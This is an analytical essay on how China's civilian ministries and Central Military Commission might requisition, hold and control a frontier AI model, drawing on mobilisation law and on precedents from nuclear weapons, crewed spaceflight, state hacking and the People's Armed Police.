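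Kimi K3 is an odd example because Moonshot planned to publish its weights, so the army would not need a law to obtain them. The argument works better for things the army can't download, such as chips and engineers. But the army can't count on getting what it needs even from the drone industry, where China has about 70% of the world's production capacity. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. An article from a Beijing defence think tank attributed most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms.

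The think tank was arguing for better mobilisation, so it had a reason to stress the problem. An AI model is also easier to supply than drones because it can be copied without factories or parts. Still, the shortfall suggests that the army does not always get what it asks for.

Because of secrecy, a unit that can't describe its real problem to an uncleared company is likely to get a generic product. The company also has a reason to withhold its best version if it doubts that military contractors will protect its code. Procurement may be harder for the most advanced systems. The army often gives suppliers of small AI projects only a few months, but a contract for a frontier model would probably need approval from the top of the Central Military Commission, which is down to two members.

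Companies with foreign business have another reason to avoid working with the military. Days after Moonshot released K3, a White House adviser accused the company of stealing capabilities from Anthropic, and the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. An acknowledged military contract would make sanctions easier to justify, and the company might lose its foreign customers and the chips it rents abroad.

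Military-civil fusion therefore seems to work well for ordinary technology from firms that want the army's business. It gives the army much less reliable access to the best work of companies that prefer other customers. The state would need to use its mobilisation laws to compel one of those companies openly.

### What the 2020 revision moved to the CMC

The text of the defence law, as revised in 2020, doesn't give the CMC as much control of mobilisation as many accounts say. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021), for example, reported that the CMC would take overall responsibility for defence-related activities, which it had earlier shared with the State Council.

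The revised law mostly moved authority over people who are in uniform or soon will be from the State Council to the CMC. The 1997 law gave the State Council a role in mobilising the armed forces' manpower and in leading reserve work and the People's Armed Police, an internal security force. Under Article 15 of the revised law, the CMC alone leads manpower mobilisation and the reserve forces, and it also leads the People's Armed Police. But under Article 14 the State Council still leads economic mobilisation.

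Under this division, an AI company could be subject to both the State Council and the CMC. The State Council would lead the economic mobilisation of its data centres, while the CMC would lead the call-up of any of its engineers who were reservists.

The revision also made mobilisation easier to justify. In Article 47 of the law, the National People's Congress added threats to China's "development interests" to the existing grounds, which were threats to its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. "Development interests" has no clear limit, so the government might apply it to a foreign blockade on chips, or even to a rival's growing lead in AI.

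### Who can order a requisition?

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 contains the detailed rules. The legislature revised it for the first time on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. The revised law defines mobilisation as measures that ensure a rapid switch between peace and war and that turn economic and social strength into defence capabilities, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

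Under Article 9 of the 2010 law, the State Council and the CMC jointly led mobilisation. The new version drops that provision. Instead, a National Defence Mobilisation Commission organises and coordinates the work under the Party's central leadership. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, concludes that the change strengthens Xi's direct role and in effect removes state bodies from decision-making. That is probably right about who would really decide, but state bodies still have to carry out the formal steps:

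1. The State Council and the CMC propose mobilisation to the legislature's Standing Committee.
2. The Standing Committee decides, and Xi issues the order as state president.
3. A military unit states what civilian property it needs.
4. A government at county level or above requisitions the property, records it and gives the owner a receipt.

The last two steps come from Article 62 of the April draft. On paper, a general who wants a data centre in Guizhou has to ask a local government to take it. Separate rules from the State Council and the CMC cover exercises and training.

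If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the CMC can use a faster procedure, starting mobilisation measures and reporting to the Standing Committee at the same time. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) suggests that the revised wording could let Beijing use the law short of war. This possibility isn't entirely new, since the 2010 law also had an emergency clause for direct threats. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) told an American congressional commission that the system covered "war and non-war emergencies". The new element in 2026 was "development interests", a phrase copied from the defence law.

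Even the emergency procedure requires the State Council to act alongside the CMC. The CMC can't start a requisition alone.

### Weights, data centres and staff

Data centres are the part of an AI system that the April draft covers most clearly. Article 61 defines civilian resources as the facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations and people own or use, and a data centre contains all of these. Officials could instead leave the data centre with its owner and impose wartime controls on information networks, which might let them order a cloud company to free up capacity.

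Model weights are harder to fit into the definition of civilian resources, because they are information and the Chinese word for "goods" in the definition normally means physical supplies. Articles 45 and 47 list technology, data and software among the things that military contractors must hold in reserve and that their suppliers must deliver to them first. According to a Thai summary of a report by Kyodo, the Japanese news agency, the final law also adds data and software to the required reserves. A lawyer could therefore argue that the drafters deliberately left data and software out of the definition.

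A company that challenged the requisition of its model weights would probably lose. Article 51 of the defence law lets the state take equipment, facilities and "other properties", which is broad enough to cover weights. An official who needed the system quickly could also requisition the servers on which the company stored them. Chinese courts are unlikely to intervene during a mobilisation.

Between April and August, the drafters added expropriation to the title of the chapter on requisition. Requisition lets the state use property that it must later return, while expropriation gives the state ownership. The Institute for the Study of War infers that the army could keep civilian assets permanently, but the defence law has allowed both since 2009, so the change is smaller than that inference suggests. The change also matters less for model weights than for ships, because the army could copy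 the weights and return the company's servers.

The rules on staff are clearer. Under the April draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform "defence service" during mobilisation, with some exemptions. The age limits do not apply to specialists with rare technical skills. Those who support military operations take orders from the military, while their employers keep paying them. The draft also lists industries that must train support teams in peacetime, including telecoms and cybersecurity. The list does not include AI development, but an AI developer that also runs a cloud service might be covered.

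Defence service covers support for operations, relief from war damage and help with public order. Using an AI model to defend a military network would fit this definition. Spending a year training the model's successor would be hard to fit within it, but Article 47 separately lets State Council departments organise technical staff to help military contractors. A person who refuses defence service first receives an order to comply, and then the county government can enforce it. Companies also face fines.

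### If the CMC asked for an unreleased model

Suppose a private company in Beijing trains a model in peacetime, finds it far better than expected at hacking and AI research, and keeps it in the laboratory. The CMC might hear of it from a researcher, or from the surveys of mobilisation resources that organisations must by law answer truthfully. The CMC then asks the founder for the model.

The founder would probably agree to some arrangement within days, knowing that officials could make it very hard for the company to operate. A contract would be the simplest legal form because nobody would have to declare a mobilisation.

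The military could take the weights almost at once. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill two terabytes, which a technician could copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. Checking the model would take longer, because the military would have to test whether the company had handed over its best version.

If the army copied the weights, the company would still have them. To be the only one with them, the army would have to find and erase every backup, including any on rented computers abroad, and then control who entered the building. The CMC commands the People's Armed Police, which could control entry because its duties under Article 22 of the defence law include guarding sites.

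Running the model would take longer to arrange. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of them to hold the weights and perhaps 32 to run one copy comfortably. The 16 that one military laboratory requested in 2025 would not be enough. The army could surely find a few dozen chips, and within weeks its analysts might be using a small number of copies. But a model this good at hacking would be most valuable if many copies could search thousands of foreign systems at once, and a thousand copies would need about 32,000 chips.

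To run a civilian AI system, the army would need a commercial data centre. Officials could requisition one quickly if they had declared a mobilisation, but the owner's staff would still have to keep it running, and the same machines might be handling payments or hospital records. Moving the chips to a military site could take months. If the AI developer had written its software for Nvidia chips and the army had Huawei's, engineers would also have to adapt the software.

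Perhaps a few dozen engineers would understand the model well enough to do this work. In peacetime the company could lend them to the army, and during a mobilisation they could come under military command. The army could have them within weeks, but it would need their goodwill to get their best, most inventive work, because an officer without their expertise would struggle to tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse.

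The army would depend on the company for updates longer than for anything else, because the company or a rival might have a better model within six months. To keep improving the model on its own, the army would need the training data, the code, the notes on failed experiments and enough chips for new training runs. The mobilisation law gives military work priority, which would help the army obtain deliveries, but the company could deliver only what it had managed to build.

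The limits on compensation would push the founder towards a deal. Article 51 of the defence law provides for fair compensation for direct economic losses, but a company that kept a copy of the weights might struggle to show such a loss, even if secrecy had destroyed the model's commercial value. The company would do better to offer the army regular updates in return for keeping the laboratory. The army might well accept, since it would get a working supplier rather than a laboratory whose engineers resented the takeover.

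This assumes that people still do most of the work of improving a model. If the model were good enough at AI research to adapt itself to Huawei's chips and design its own successor, the army could manage with the weights, a large data centre and far fewer of the company's engineers. The models most likely to tempt the army into a takeover would therefore also be the easiest for it to run without the company.

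## Who ended up holding China's earlier strategic technologies?

China's leaders have decided several times who should hold a new source of national power. A civilian ministry built the country's nuclear weapons, but a missile force under the Central Military Commission (CMC) holds them. The military equipment system runs crewed spaceflight, though it has little military use. Much of China's foreign hacking seems to have moved from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to a civilian intelligence ministry. In 2018 the CMC took sole command of the People's Armed Police. The police are a body of troops, not a technology, but their transfer shows why leaders might want to take a powerful instrument away from other officials.

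### How a premier's commission got the bomb built

The Party leadership decided in January 1955 to develop atomic energy and, less publicly, an atomic bomb. The job went to a new ministry under the State Council, known from 1958 as the Second Ministry of Machine Building. The ministry ran the uranium plants, the reactors and the weapons institute.

This ministry was only loosely civilian. A defence science commission under Marshal Nie Rongzhen oversaw it from 1958, according to Wikipedia's *Second Ministry of Machine Building*. The weapons institute had no test site of its own at first, so it borrowed a firing range from the PLA's engineers, according to *Selections From 'China Today: Nuclear Industry'* (Foreign Broadcast Information Service, 1988), a US government translation of an official Chinese history.

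By 1962 the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, and China was coming out of a famine. The ministry proposed to test a bomb within two years. Mao Zedong approved and told everyone involved to cooperate, and the Politburo set up the Central Special Commission to make sure they did. *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025) lists the commission's fifteen members: Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. They came from both the State Council and the CMC. Two of the vice-premiers were marshals, and a third, Luo Ruiqing, was also the PLA's chief of staff.

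The commission could move people, materials and money between organisations that didn't answer to one another. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone put more than 30 institutes to work on over 300 related projects. In November 1962 the commission put the atomic bomb ahead of other advanced weapons. As the country concentrated on the bomb, work on nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank.

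Zhou Enlai also supervised the test. General Zhang Aiping, who ran the preparations, reported to him over a special telephone line, according to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel. In September 1964 the commission spent two days discussing when to test. Zhou then gave Mao three options in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964): test that autumn, wait until spring and drop a second bomb from an aircraft, or delay longer for strategic reasons. He wanted an answer within three days because preparations would take at least twenty days.

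Mao chose to hold the test in the autumn, and the bomb exploded on 16 October. Premier Zhou Enlai had intended only eight people to know the date in advance, including the CMC's two vice-chairmen. Zhou directed the project and senior soldiers took part throughout, but Mao, who chaired both the Party and the CMC, made the final decision.

### When did the army get it?

China's 1964 nuclear device sat on a tower, and nobody could have used it in a war. An aircraft dropped a nuclear bomb in a test in May 1965. In October 1966 a missile carried a live nuclear warhead to its target, and in June 1967 China tested a hydrogen bomb.

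Preparations for the missile test began after a CMC meeting in early 1966, where the technical institutions reported on whether it could work. But Zhou Enlai chaired the 11 March meeting that decided to go ahead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*. The paper rejects a claim that the missile force and radical Red Guards had pushed for the test.

That force, the Second Artillery, did not yet exist in March. China Daily's *Armed Forces* (2009) dates its founding to 1 July 1966, while *PLA Second Artillery Corps* (2011), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, gives 6 June. The PLA had operated ground-launched missiles since 1959, so the new force brought together units that already belonged to the PLA. In 1967 the CMC issued regulations that placed the force's development, deployment and operations under its direct command, bypassing the regional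 commanders who controlled most other troops (Cunningham, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, 2019).

The official history says that research and production units "turned over" thermonuclear weapons from the late 1960s, but it gives no exact date for the first handover of weapons. China put its first nuclear units on alert during the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, so the PLA must have had some kind of nuclear force by then.

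Custody of the weapons did not bring control of their development. After the tests succeeded, Zhou Enlai passed his approval powers down to the Second Ministry and let two defence bodies oversee parts of the nuclear programme, while the Central Special Commission turned to missiles and satellites. The commission's members were still discussing weapons priorities with a leading scientist in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015), an American military university's publisher. Civilian facilities may still contribute to new warheads today. The Pentagon believes that Beijing intends to use its civilian nuclear infrastructure to make plutonium for weapons, while China insists that its two new fast reactors are for civilian use only.

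### Keeping warheads from the missile crews

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in 2026. China stores nearly all of them separately from their missiles, many in a central depot under the Qinling mountains. A dedicated base of the Rocket Force (called the Second Artillery before 2016) looks after the stockpile. *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes Mark Stokes, who described a peacetime system for managing warheads that was separate from the units that would fire them.

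Before a missile brigade can launch, the leadership has to raise the alert level, and specialist units have to bring the warheads and help fit them. The brigade then needs a formal launch order from the CMC. Cunningham writes that both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise an alert or a launch. The Chinese government's report for an arms control conference in April 2026 mentions only the CMC when it describes this process.

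China's leaders keep warheads in a few depots even though this leaves them more exposed to a surprise attack. Cunningham finds that whenever strict control has conflicted with the force's ability to survive, the leaders have preferred control. Kristensen and colleagues think the recent purges make the leaders even less likely to release warheads to the missile units in normal times. So a small, closely watched part of the PLA holds the warheads on behalf of a few leaders who don't entirely trust the rest of the PLA.

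Leaders who thought of an AI model as a weapon might want the same arrangement, but a model does nothing on a switched-off server, while a warhead stored inside a mountain still deters an enemy. To get much from the model, the army would have to run it every day, on thousands of chips, for analysts and hackers in many places. China's missile submarines are a closer comparison, because they can't deter anyone on patrol if their warheads are in Shaanxi. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines do carry warheads, but nobody has confirmed it.

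Handing over an AI model would also differ from handing over a warhead, because a company could keep its own copy of the model, whereas a factory no longer has the warhead once a truck takes it to an army depot.

The Second Ministry also had no shareholders or customers. When the state cut back work on nuclear medicine and nuclear power to finish the bomb, scientists changed jobs, but no company lost its income. If officials told ByteDance to stop serving Doubao's hundreds of millions of users and work on a military model instead, the public would notice the same day.

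China took just over two years to go from exploding a nuclear device on a tower to putting a warhead on a missile, and the army got its weapons later still. This weakens the common claim that AI differs from the bomb because a bomb is finished on a particular day and a model never is. The nuclear programme did, however, have a series of tests that everybody understood. An AI developer could test a model's hacking skill, but officials might argue for months about what the score meant.

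### Why soldiers run the space station

China's crewed space programme began in 1992. The China Manned Space Agency runs it under the CMC's Equipment Development Department, according to the 2026 text of Wikipedia's *China Manned Space Program*. *Many Chinese military arrests touch on crewed spaceflight agency*, published in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, also places the agency under the department. State aerospace companies build the rockets and spacecraft, and heads of such companies have sat on the agency's governing committee.

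Human spaceflight is an unusual responsibility for a weapons department. The agency plans to expand the Tiangong space station to six modules and to land people on the Moon as early as 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Chinese HSF Launches Automated and Crewed* (2026). The Strategist judges that human spaceflight itself has little military value, although some of its technology could have military uses.

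Civilians run part of China's space program. The China National Space Administration, a civilian agency, sends robotic probes to the Moon and Mars, often with foreign instruments aboard, according to The Planetary Society's *The China National Space Administration (CNSA)*. A civilian agency is therefore in charge of landing robots on the Moon, while a military one is in charge of landing people there. Military usefulness can't explain this split, because probes and astronauts are about equally useless in a war.

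History better explains why the PLA runs the crewed space programme. The programme developed under a defence science commission that answered to both the State Council and the CMC. When the leadership broke up the commission in 1998, the programme and the launch sites went to a new PLA armaments department, which became the Equipment Development Department in 2016. The PLA already had the launch crews, the tracking stations and the pilots who became astronauts, and nobody has had a strong enough reason to move them since.

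If that is right, the precedent favours civilian control of AI, because frontier AI began in companies under civilian regulators. But inertia is a weak force. It kept a programme in place when little depended on who ran it, and control of a decisive AI system would matter much more.

The programme also bears on whether the CMC could run a large AI project after the purges. Li Shangfu, the disgraced defence minister, led the crewed space agency for five years, and The Strategist links many of the other purged officials to the agency's work. Yet the agency has kept launching crews, most recently on Shenzhou 23. A military organisation can evidently lose its leaders and still do something very difficult. But the agency had three decades of practice and established state contractors, which a military AI laboratory would lack.

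Like AI models but unlike spacecraft, China's BeiDou satellite navigation system has a mass market. The military operates the satellites, and ordinary phones, taxis and fishing boats use the signal. So everyday commercial use doesn't by itself keep a technology out of military hands. An army that held a model's weights could in principle let companies sell access to the model in much the same way. But the state paid for BeiDou from the beginning and never had to take it from anybody.

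### Hacking moved towards the spies

About a decade ago, the Chinese hackers best known abroad were soldiers. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking into companies to steal trade secrets. In July 2021, the United States and its allies blamed a huge intrusion into Microsoft's email servers on hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which is under the State Council.

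By 2022 the ministry's rise was established enough for an American congressional commission to ask a former FBI analyst about it (Kozy, 2022, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). *The PLA's Cyber Operations Go Dark* (Uren, 2024) summarises a later study of thirty years of Chinese hacking, which covers both the ministry's growth and the PLA's reorganisation.

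China never announced a transfer, so the evidence comes from foreign governments and security firms, which can count only the intrusions they detect and must then work out who was responsible. A fall in detected PLA operations could mean that the army was spying less or hiding it better. Uren's title suggests that better hiding is at least part of the explanation. In 2020, American prosecutors also charged four more PLA members over the theft of about 145 million Americans' records from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, well after the shift had supposedly begun.

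The PLA remained active in the field. In 2017, its National University of Defense Technology won China's first "robot hacking" contest, in which software finds, repairs and exploits flaws without human help. Two years later the military was running such contests itself, and by 2021 a laboratory of the Equipment Development Department had hosted one, according to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*. CSET notes that organising the contests lets the PLA assess the best tools and talent.

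These facts fit a division of labour better than a full transfer. The ministry took on much of the peacetime spying, often through contractors, while the PLA concentrated on preparing for war, which is now the job of the Cyberspace Force created in 2024. The PLA's network forces were reorganising from the end of 2015, which gave the ministry a chance to expand its role. Public exposure may also have mattered, since a government is more embarrassed when its uniformed officers are indicted than when its contractors are.

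### Forty-eight hours to report a flaw

Hackers need software flaws that the software's makers haven't fixed. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of finding them. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* points out that companies must report a flaw before they repair it or make it public. The government therefore learns about the flaw before most of the software's users do.

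MIIT has its own platform for these reports, but the government also encourages companies to send them to other databases. One belongs to a centre that the Ministry of State Security oversees, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*.

Accounts differ in how confidently they describe the next step. The Strategist considers it reasonable to assume that the intelligence ministry benefits. The Record, relying on a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that state-sponsored hackers receive the information. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states flatly that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Proving that a particular attack relied on a submitted flaw is harder, because the attackers could have found the same flaw independently.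 Still, an intelligence service that receives a steady supply of unrepaired flaws very likely uses some of them.

The law sends the reports to a civilian ministry, and the best-documented route from there leads to a second civilian ministry. The PLA may get some of the reports by other routes, but none of the sources describes it as the main beneficiary.

A small number of hackers supply many of the software flaws that reach China's Ministry of State Security. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, published an analysis of the country's leading hackers, many of whom had made their names at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Vancouver. They work for the companies that pass the most flaws to the ministry. A change at a few firms could therefore affect the whole supply, much as the loss of a few dozen engineers could cripple an AI laboratory.

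The reporting rule also shows how the state can get what a private company produces without owning the company. The government gets the discoveries of Alibaba's security engineers, for example, though they still work for Alibaba. China has no equivalent rule for model weights or the results of capability tests, but the existing rule already covers some of what AI produces. If a Chinese company uses a model to find fifty flaws in its own network products on Monday, it must report them to MIIT by Wednesday.

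### The People's Armed Police

The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force of several hundred thousand that guards buildings, puts down riots and supports the army in war. The State Council and the CMC used to share control of it. The State Council exercised its part mainly through the Ministry of Public Security, and provincial leaders could call on nearby units. On 1 January 2018 the CMC took sole command, and the revised defence law later codified the change.

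Officials said the transfer would secure the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. Many outside analysts think it reflected a more specific worry that local leaders or security chiefs might use the force for their own ends. In 2012 the police chief of Chongqing fled to an American consulate in the next province, and Bo Xilai, the city's Party leader and a rival of Xi, reportedly sent armed police after him. Provincial leaders can still ask for the force's help, but its troops now take their orders from the military chain of command.

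During 2018 the leadership moved the firefighters and border guards out of the People's Armed Police, which the CMC commands, and into civilian agencies. It also moved the coast guard into the force. It seems to have given the CMC the units that were mainly for coercion.

Chinese leaders had changed direction before. According to CLAWS, the Second Artillery's headquarters came from that of an internal security force the leadership had disbanded in 1966. The PLA absorbed that force's troops, the shared arrangement returned with the People's Armed Police in 1982, and the CMC took over again in 2018. The leadership evidently doesn't regard such arrangements as permanent.

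The police case is a limited comparison for AI, since no company built the force, nobody sells its services, and a provincial leader who loses a regiment can't keep a copy. It is still relevant because Xi might have the same motive with AI. If a system could watch every official in a province, or let a few people do the work of a whole security bureau, he might want to keep it from other politicians whether or not it was useful against the United States. A local leader with a secret copy would worry him more than one with a few hundred armed police, and would be harder to discover.

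### Three to one for the military?

| Case | Who directed it | Who built or supplied it | Who holds it now | When control changed | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The Central Special Commission under Zhou Enlai, from 1962 | The Second Ministry, with help from the Academy of Sciences and the PLA | The Rocket Force, under the CMC | Gradually, from the late 1960s | The PLA had the missiles, and leaders wanted strict control |
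| Crewed spaceflight | A joint defence science commission, then the PLA | State aerospace companies | An agency under the CMC's Equipment Development Department | 1998, when joint oversight ended | The PLA already ran the launch sites |
| Foreign hacking | The PLA and the Ministry of State Security, separately | Their own staff, contractors and private researchers | The ministry for much of the peacetime spying, the PLA for war | From about 2015, with no public order | Division of labour, and perhaps exposure |
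| People's Armed Police | The State Council and the CMC together | The state | The CMC alone | January 2018 | To keep the force from other officials |

Three of the four technologies ended up under the CMC, but the PLA had been involved in all three from early on, and it took none of them from an unwilling private owner. Four cases are also too few to support a rule, especially when the leaders who made the decisions ranged from Mao to Xi.

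Of China's earlier strategic technologies, hacking most closely resembles frontier AI, at least as AI stands in late 2026. Private companies employ many of the best people. Hackers can copy a tool in seconds, so several agencies can hold the same one. The work never ends, because defenders fix old flaws and attackers look for new ones, just as new AI models soon replace old ones. The state has mostly got what it wanted through reporting rules and contracts, without taking over the firms. If AI follows this pattern, the civilian security services and the PLA will each have their own access to models that companies keep building.

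The comparison between AI models and software flaws is imperfect. A flaw loses most of its value once somebody repairs it, while a good model stays useful for months. Hackers can work from an ordinary office, but a frontier model needs a data centre, which, like a uranium enrichment plant, is expensive, conspicuous and easy to guard. An undisclosed flaw has no everyday commercial use, so a company gives up little by reporting it, whereas a model may be the company's entire business.

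People who expect AI to become decisive tend to prefer the nuclear comparison. They argue that leaders would act according to the stakes, and that nobody has ever left a weapon that could settle a war to contractors and an intelligence ministry. They can also answer the objection that models are commercial and easy to copy, since both traits depend partly on policy. A government could forbid a model's release, cut the laboratory off from the internet and confine the weights to one guarded site, which would make the model much more like a warhead.

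The argument is a serious one, and it grows stronger the more capable the models become.

The nuclear history gives less reason to expect a quick military takeover. The bomb stayed with its builders for several years after the first test, under a commission that the premier led. An AI model that took as long to reach the army would be obsolete when it arrived.

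## If Xi Jinping heads both chains, does the choice between them matter?

Xi Jinping can give orders to ministers and to generals, so it may seem pointless to ask which of them would hold a decisive AI system. The argument has three steps:

1. Xi leads the Party, which runs the civilian state, and he chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which runs the armed forces.
2. Both hierarchies obey him.
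3. So whichever of them holds the AI, Xi holds it.

Xi became head of both the Party and the CMC in 2012 and state president the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). But different people have held the Party and CMC posts before. Jiang Zemin kept the CMC for two years after giving up the Party leadership, and during that time a military AI system would have been under him and a ministry's system under Hu Jintao. Xi is in his seventies, and whichever body gets the first decisive system may still have it when someone else is in charge.

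The claim that both hierarchies obey Xi is harder to check, though there is plenty of evidence for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) found that Xi's power had grown so much that Party media now praise "decision by one authority", once a term of criticism. Perry's *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (2024) reviews a book by Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, who think Xi has centralised power more than anyone since Mao and makes decisions that the Politburo Standing Committee used to make together.

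### The commissions Xi gave away

Xi doesn't personally run civilian AI policy. In mid-2025 he headed five of the ten bodies that likely make up the Party's central commissions, according to Hope and colleagues.

| Head | Party body |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Deepening reform; law-based governance; financial and economic affairs; foreign affairs; auditing |
| Cai Qi | Cyberspace affairs; institutional organisation |
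| Ding Xuexiang | Science and technology |
| Li Qiang, the premier | Finance |
| Huai Jinpeng | Education |

The list leaves out two other commissions that Xi has chaired, one for national security and one for military-civil fusion.

The two commissions closest to AI are among those Xi doesn't head. He set up the cyberspace body in 2014 and led it until he reportedly handed it to Cai in 2023, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The Party never announced the change, which the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* describes as the first time since 2012 that Xi had passed such a role to another official. Ding's job as head of the science and technology body became public only when the state news agency mentioned it in a report on a speech to scientists. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist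 Party science and technology body*, took this as a sign that Xi was delegating more. In July 2026, Ding was still the leader urging the country's top scientists to use AI in research, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

Xi can delegate a commission without losing control of it. The South China Morning Post's sources said that Cai still answers to Xi and keeps him informed. But the handovers create a difference between the two hierarchies that is missing from the three-step argument. Li, Cai and Ding all sit on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, and their jobs could bring them into contact with a frontier model under civilian control. Xi is the only member of that committee with direct responsibility for the military. If the CMC had the model, he might be the only senior politician who knew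 what it could do.

### Bargaining under a strong leader

In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described China's system as "fragmented authoritarianism". In their account, a leader who wants a new policy needs many Party, government and military bodies to carry it out. Each can ask for changes because it has something the policy requires, such as money, staff or local knowledge. Policy therefore moves forward by negotiation, usually in small steps, and officials who dislike an instruction can carry it out slowly or withhold information.

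Scholars disagree about whether this still describes China under Xi. In *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, the political scientist Lim Jaehwan (2021) tested the idea on military-civil fusion, a demanding test because Xi had made the policy his own. Lim found that the planning agency, the body that supervises state-owned companies and the military still seemed to want different things. About a dozen arms conglomerates also controlled everything from research to procurement in their own fields, and they stood to lose from reform. Lim concluded that it was too early to say the bargaining had ended, but suggested that leaders might have left officials some freedom on purpose.

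Lim's case is less useful for predicting what would happen in a crisis, because everybody has time to bargain over an industrial reform that lasts ten years. An order to deliver a set of model weights within days would not leave time for that.

By contrast, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* argues that the old model no longer describes China's foreign policy, and proposes "flexible authoritarianism" instead. Perry uses "fused authoritarianism" for Xi's goal of a disciplined Party wholly loyal to its leader. Perry doesn't claim that Xi has achieved it, and the books in the review disagree on whether he has.

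The most useful evidence comes from Dali Yang's study of the first Covid-19 outbreak. Officials in Wuhan silenced doctors who tried to warn the public. Nobody activated the expensive national reporting system China had built after the SARS epidemic, and the head of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media. Then Xi gave instructions, and officials confined more than ten million people to the city for 76 days.

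When Xi knows about a problem and gives a clear order, the system carries it out forcefully. Until then, other people with careers to protect decide what he hears. Staff at a laboratory with an alarming test result are in the same position as the Wuhan officials in December 2019, because their news could bring either a reward or an investigation.

### Surprised by his own army

The military is even harder for outsiders to see into. Under Deng Xiaoping, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) reduced its role in politics, and in return civilians mostly left it alone. *Large and In Charge* (Saunders and Wuthnow, 2019) explains that this left civilian leaders with limited knowledge of the PLA's finances, its research and perhaps some of its operations. The CMC's chairman was the only real link between the civilian elite and the PLA.

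That link sometimes failed. In January 2007 the PLA tested an anti-satellite weapon, and the foreign reaction seems to have surprised Hu Jintao. In January 2011 it test-flew a new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary was in Beijing. Of several possible explanations, Saunders and Wuthnow find it most convincing that nobody had told Hu and his advisers the exact details and timing. They don't think the army was disobeying him. Hu led the Party and chaired the CMC on both dates, so holding both titles was not enough to keep him informed about the PLA's weapons tests.

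Xi pays much closer attention. He reportedly spends about half a day a week in his CMC office on personnel and helps choose officers down to the level of group army commander, according to Wuthnow in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*. Yet Wuthnow finds that Xi kept one crucial part of the old bargain by still letting the PLA police itself. He didn't bring in civilian inspectors or auditors, or make the PLA share sensitive information with the ministries. The political commissars who are supposed to keep units loyal are officers themselves, as is Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, although he is also a deputy head of the Party's main disciplinary body.

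Wuthnow's essay is partly out of date because it appeared before the largest purges. It describes the removals as narrow, which they no longer are, and lists Zhang Youxia among the trusted agents Xi had placed in key posts. Xi has since had Zhang expelled. The removal of the country's most powerful general suggests that Xi can punish almost anyone, which supports the view that his control is complete. But Xi had kept Zhang past the normal retirement age and depended on him for years before the Party accused him of disloyalty, so he may be slow to find out whom to punish.

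### What a custodian can keep from a leader

Xi can't inspect a model himself, so he would rely on reports, and a few people control which ones reach him. On the military side, Wuthnow calls the CMC's General Office the key gatekeeper. On the civilian side, Cai Qi runs both the cyberspace commission and the Central Committee's General Office, which Hope and colleagues describe as a political gatekeeper. If the Cyberspace Administration of China tested a model and found something alarming, its report could pass through Cai twice before reaching Xi.

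The reports leave a lot of room for judgement. To measure how well a model hacks, testers give it tools, write instructions and let it try many times. A team that spends a month on this will often get the model to perform much better than a team that spends an afternoon. Suppose an army laboratory wants a bigger budget and reports that a model can disable a foreign power grid, while a ministry that fears losing the same model to the army calls it a good programming assistant. Both could be honest about the tests they ran. Xi could ask another team for a second opinion, but he would have to give more people access to the model.

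The body that controls the AI also determines which uses are ready when Xi needs them. If the PLA had spent a year preparing a model for cyberattacks, it could offer Xi an attack within hours of a crisis over Taiwan, but it might have nothing ready for calming a bank run. An economic ministry would have prepared for the bank run instead. Xi could order either body to do the other's job, but that would take weeks, and in a crisis leaders tend to choose from the options already prepared.

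The problem grows if Xi comes to rely on the AI for advice. Whoever writes the model's standing instructions, or chooses the documents it can search, can slant its answers without altering any report. An engineer could adjust the model once, whereas an aide has to slant each briefing and may get caught.

So the third step of the argument doesn't follow. Xi would have the final say over a decisive system under either hierarchy, but whichever hierarchy held the system would largely determine how much he knew when he used it.

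### Who could turn it against him?

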